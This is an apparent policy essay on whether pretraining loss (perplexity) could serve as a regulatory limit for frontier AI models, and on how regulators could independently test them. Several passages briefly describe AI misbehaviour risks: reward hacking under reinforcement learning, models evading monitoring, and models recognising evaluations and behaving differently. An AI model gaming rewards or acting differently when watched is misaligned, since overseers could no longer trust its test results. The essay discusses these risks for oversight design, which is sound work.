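In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the whole industry use loss to track AI progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's figures as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and a log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

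The figures cover 13 base models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data. Pachocki said that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further leaps between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

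Progress towards those limits has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the figures as support for its title from inside a closed laboratory. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Outsiders can't tell how much came from compute and how much from better methods, and a regulator has the same problem with a single training log.

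In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss had earlier barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period, GPT-4.5 aside, came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. This fits Caputo's (2025) warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models. The steep fall in loss in 2026 suggests that this assumption is still partly right.

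#### Same loss, different abilities

Anthropic replied on 4 December, in the article that accompanied its statement about the 10^26 line. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The best evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 reports these figures from the article:

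| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The public version of the index supports the ranking of the two reasoning models. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's scores. But the two scales aren't directly comparable because Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the institute. A regulator could not reproduce Anthropic's scores without those benchmarks.

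Epoch AI also explains that only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as METR measures it. If that held on Anthropic's version, the 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 would correspond to tasks more than eight times as long, at the same loss.

#### The arguments on each side

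According to IT之家, Kaplan also argued that developers could manipulate loss more easily once a limit made it a target. A limit on pretraining alone might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company. He also suggested that developers wait for a period before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

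Pachocki had already acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity: labs use different test data, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it ignores advances outside pretraining such as step-by-step reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go. He argued for using it anyway because the benchmarks that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, and a benchmark can detect only abilities that somebody thought to test for. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

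Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone. A loss of 0.904 in a training log fits both GPT-4o and o1, so a regulator can't use it to confirm a claim about what the finished model can do. Loss can still cast doubt on a claim. If a developer described a model as unremarkable but its loss was far below that of earlier models, an official would have good reason to ask for tests.

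#### Comparing loss between companies

A regulator that wanted to use loss would have to measure it the same way for every company. Each model divides text into tokens with its own tokenizer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another has a loss of 1.0 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The second model is slightly better despite its higher loss, because it needs 0.321 bits to predict each byte of text, against 0.325 for the first. thezvi notes a concern that even the figures within OpenAI's series may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

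Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, said that other laboratories might need to report bits per byte and that the industry would need different test sets.

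A regulator could keep its own private test set. Testing a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 280 H100-hours at 20% utilisation, which costs about $500 at the rental price used earlier. To keep the text out of developers' training data, the regulator would have to run the test on a machine the developer couldn't read.

### Independent testing

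To check a developer's claim about a finished model, someone else has to test the model. The AI Office can do this under Article 92, with as much access as the provider's employees have. Accounts of its first months of enforcement describe written requests for information but no such tests.

The power to make the provider switch off logging of the tests is important because a provider that can read the questions can train its next model to answer or refuse them. The regulator would then need a new set.

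#### Access to the right model

Testers need the released checkpoint and any stronger version the developer uses internally. An ordinary customer account isn't enough, because the developer can change the model behind it during the tests. With access to the weights, testers could also confirm the hash and briefly fine-tune the model to see whether a little extra training brings out abilities it doesn't normally show.

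They also need a version without safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the test doesn't show whether it knows how. The Commission has said that safeguards don't remove a model from the systemic-risk class, so tests with the safeguards on can't establish whether a model belongs in it. Employee-level access should include a version without safeguards wherever the developer's own safety staff have one. Testing with the safeguards on is still useful as a separate check on whether they work.

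#### Enough attempts and enough time

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts will fail all of the first ten about 90% of the time. Testers need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If each attempt takes an AI agent 16 hours, testing a single task requires almost 4,800 hours of running time. Testers can run the attempts in parallel, but only if the developer gives them enough computing power.

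Designing the tasks takes even longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who tested public models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The 30 days of early access that developers may offer under the American order of June 2026 are probably enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones.

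#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of evaluations complicates this apparent improvement. A regulator that runs its own tests has the same problem, even with more access.

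#### Evaluators inside the company

Testers who arrive after release see only the finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could record the hash of the checkpoint on the day they tested it and see whether training continued. They could also ask about tests the company ran but left out of its report. Anthropic would still choose whether to admit them, and its redactions of METR's report show how much it can keep from the public under such an arrangement. The AI Office doesn't need a company's invitation, but it would have to know that a model exists before it could ask to test it.
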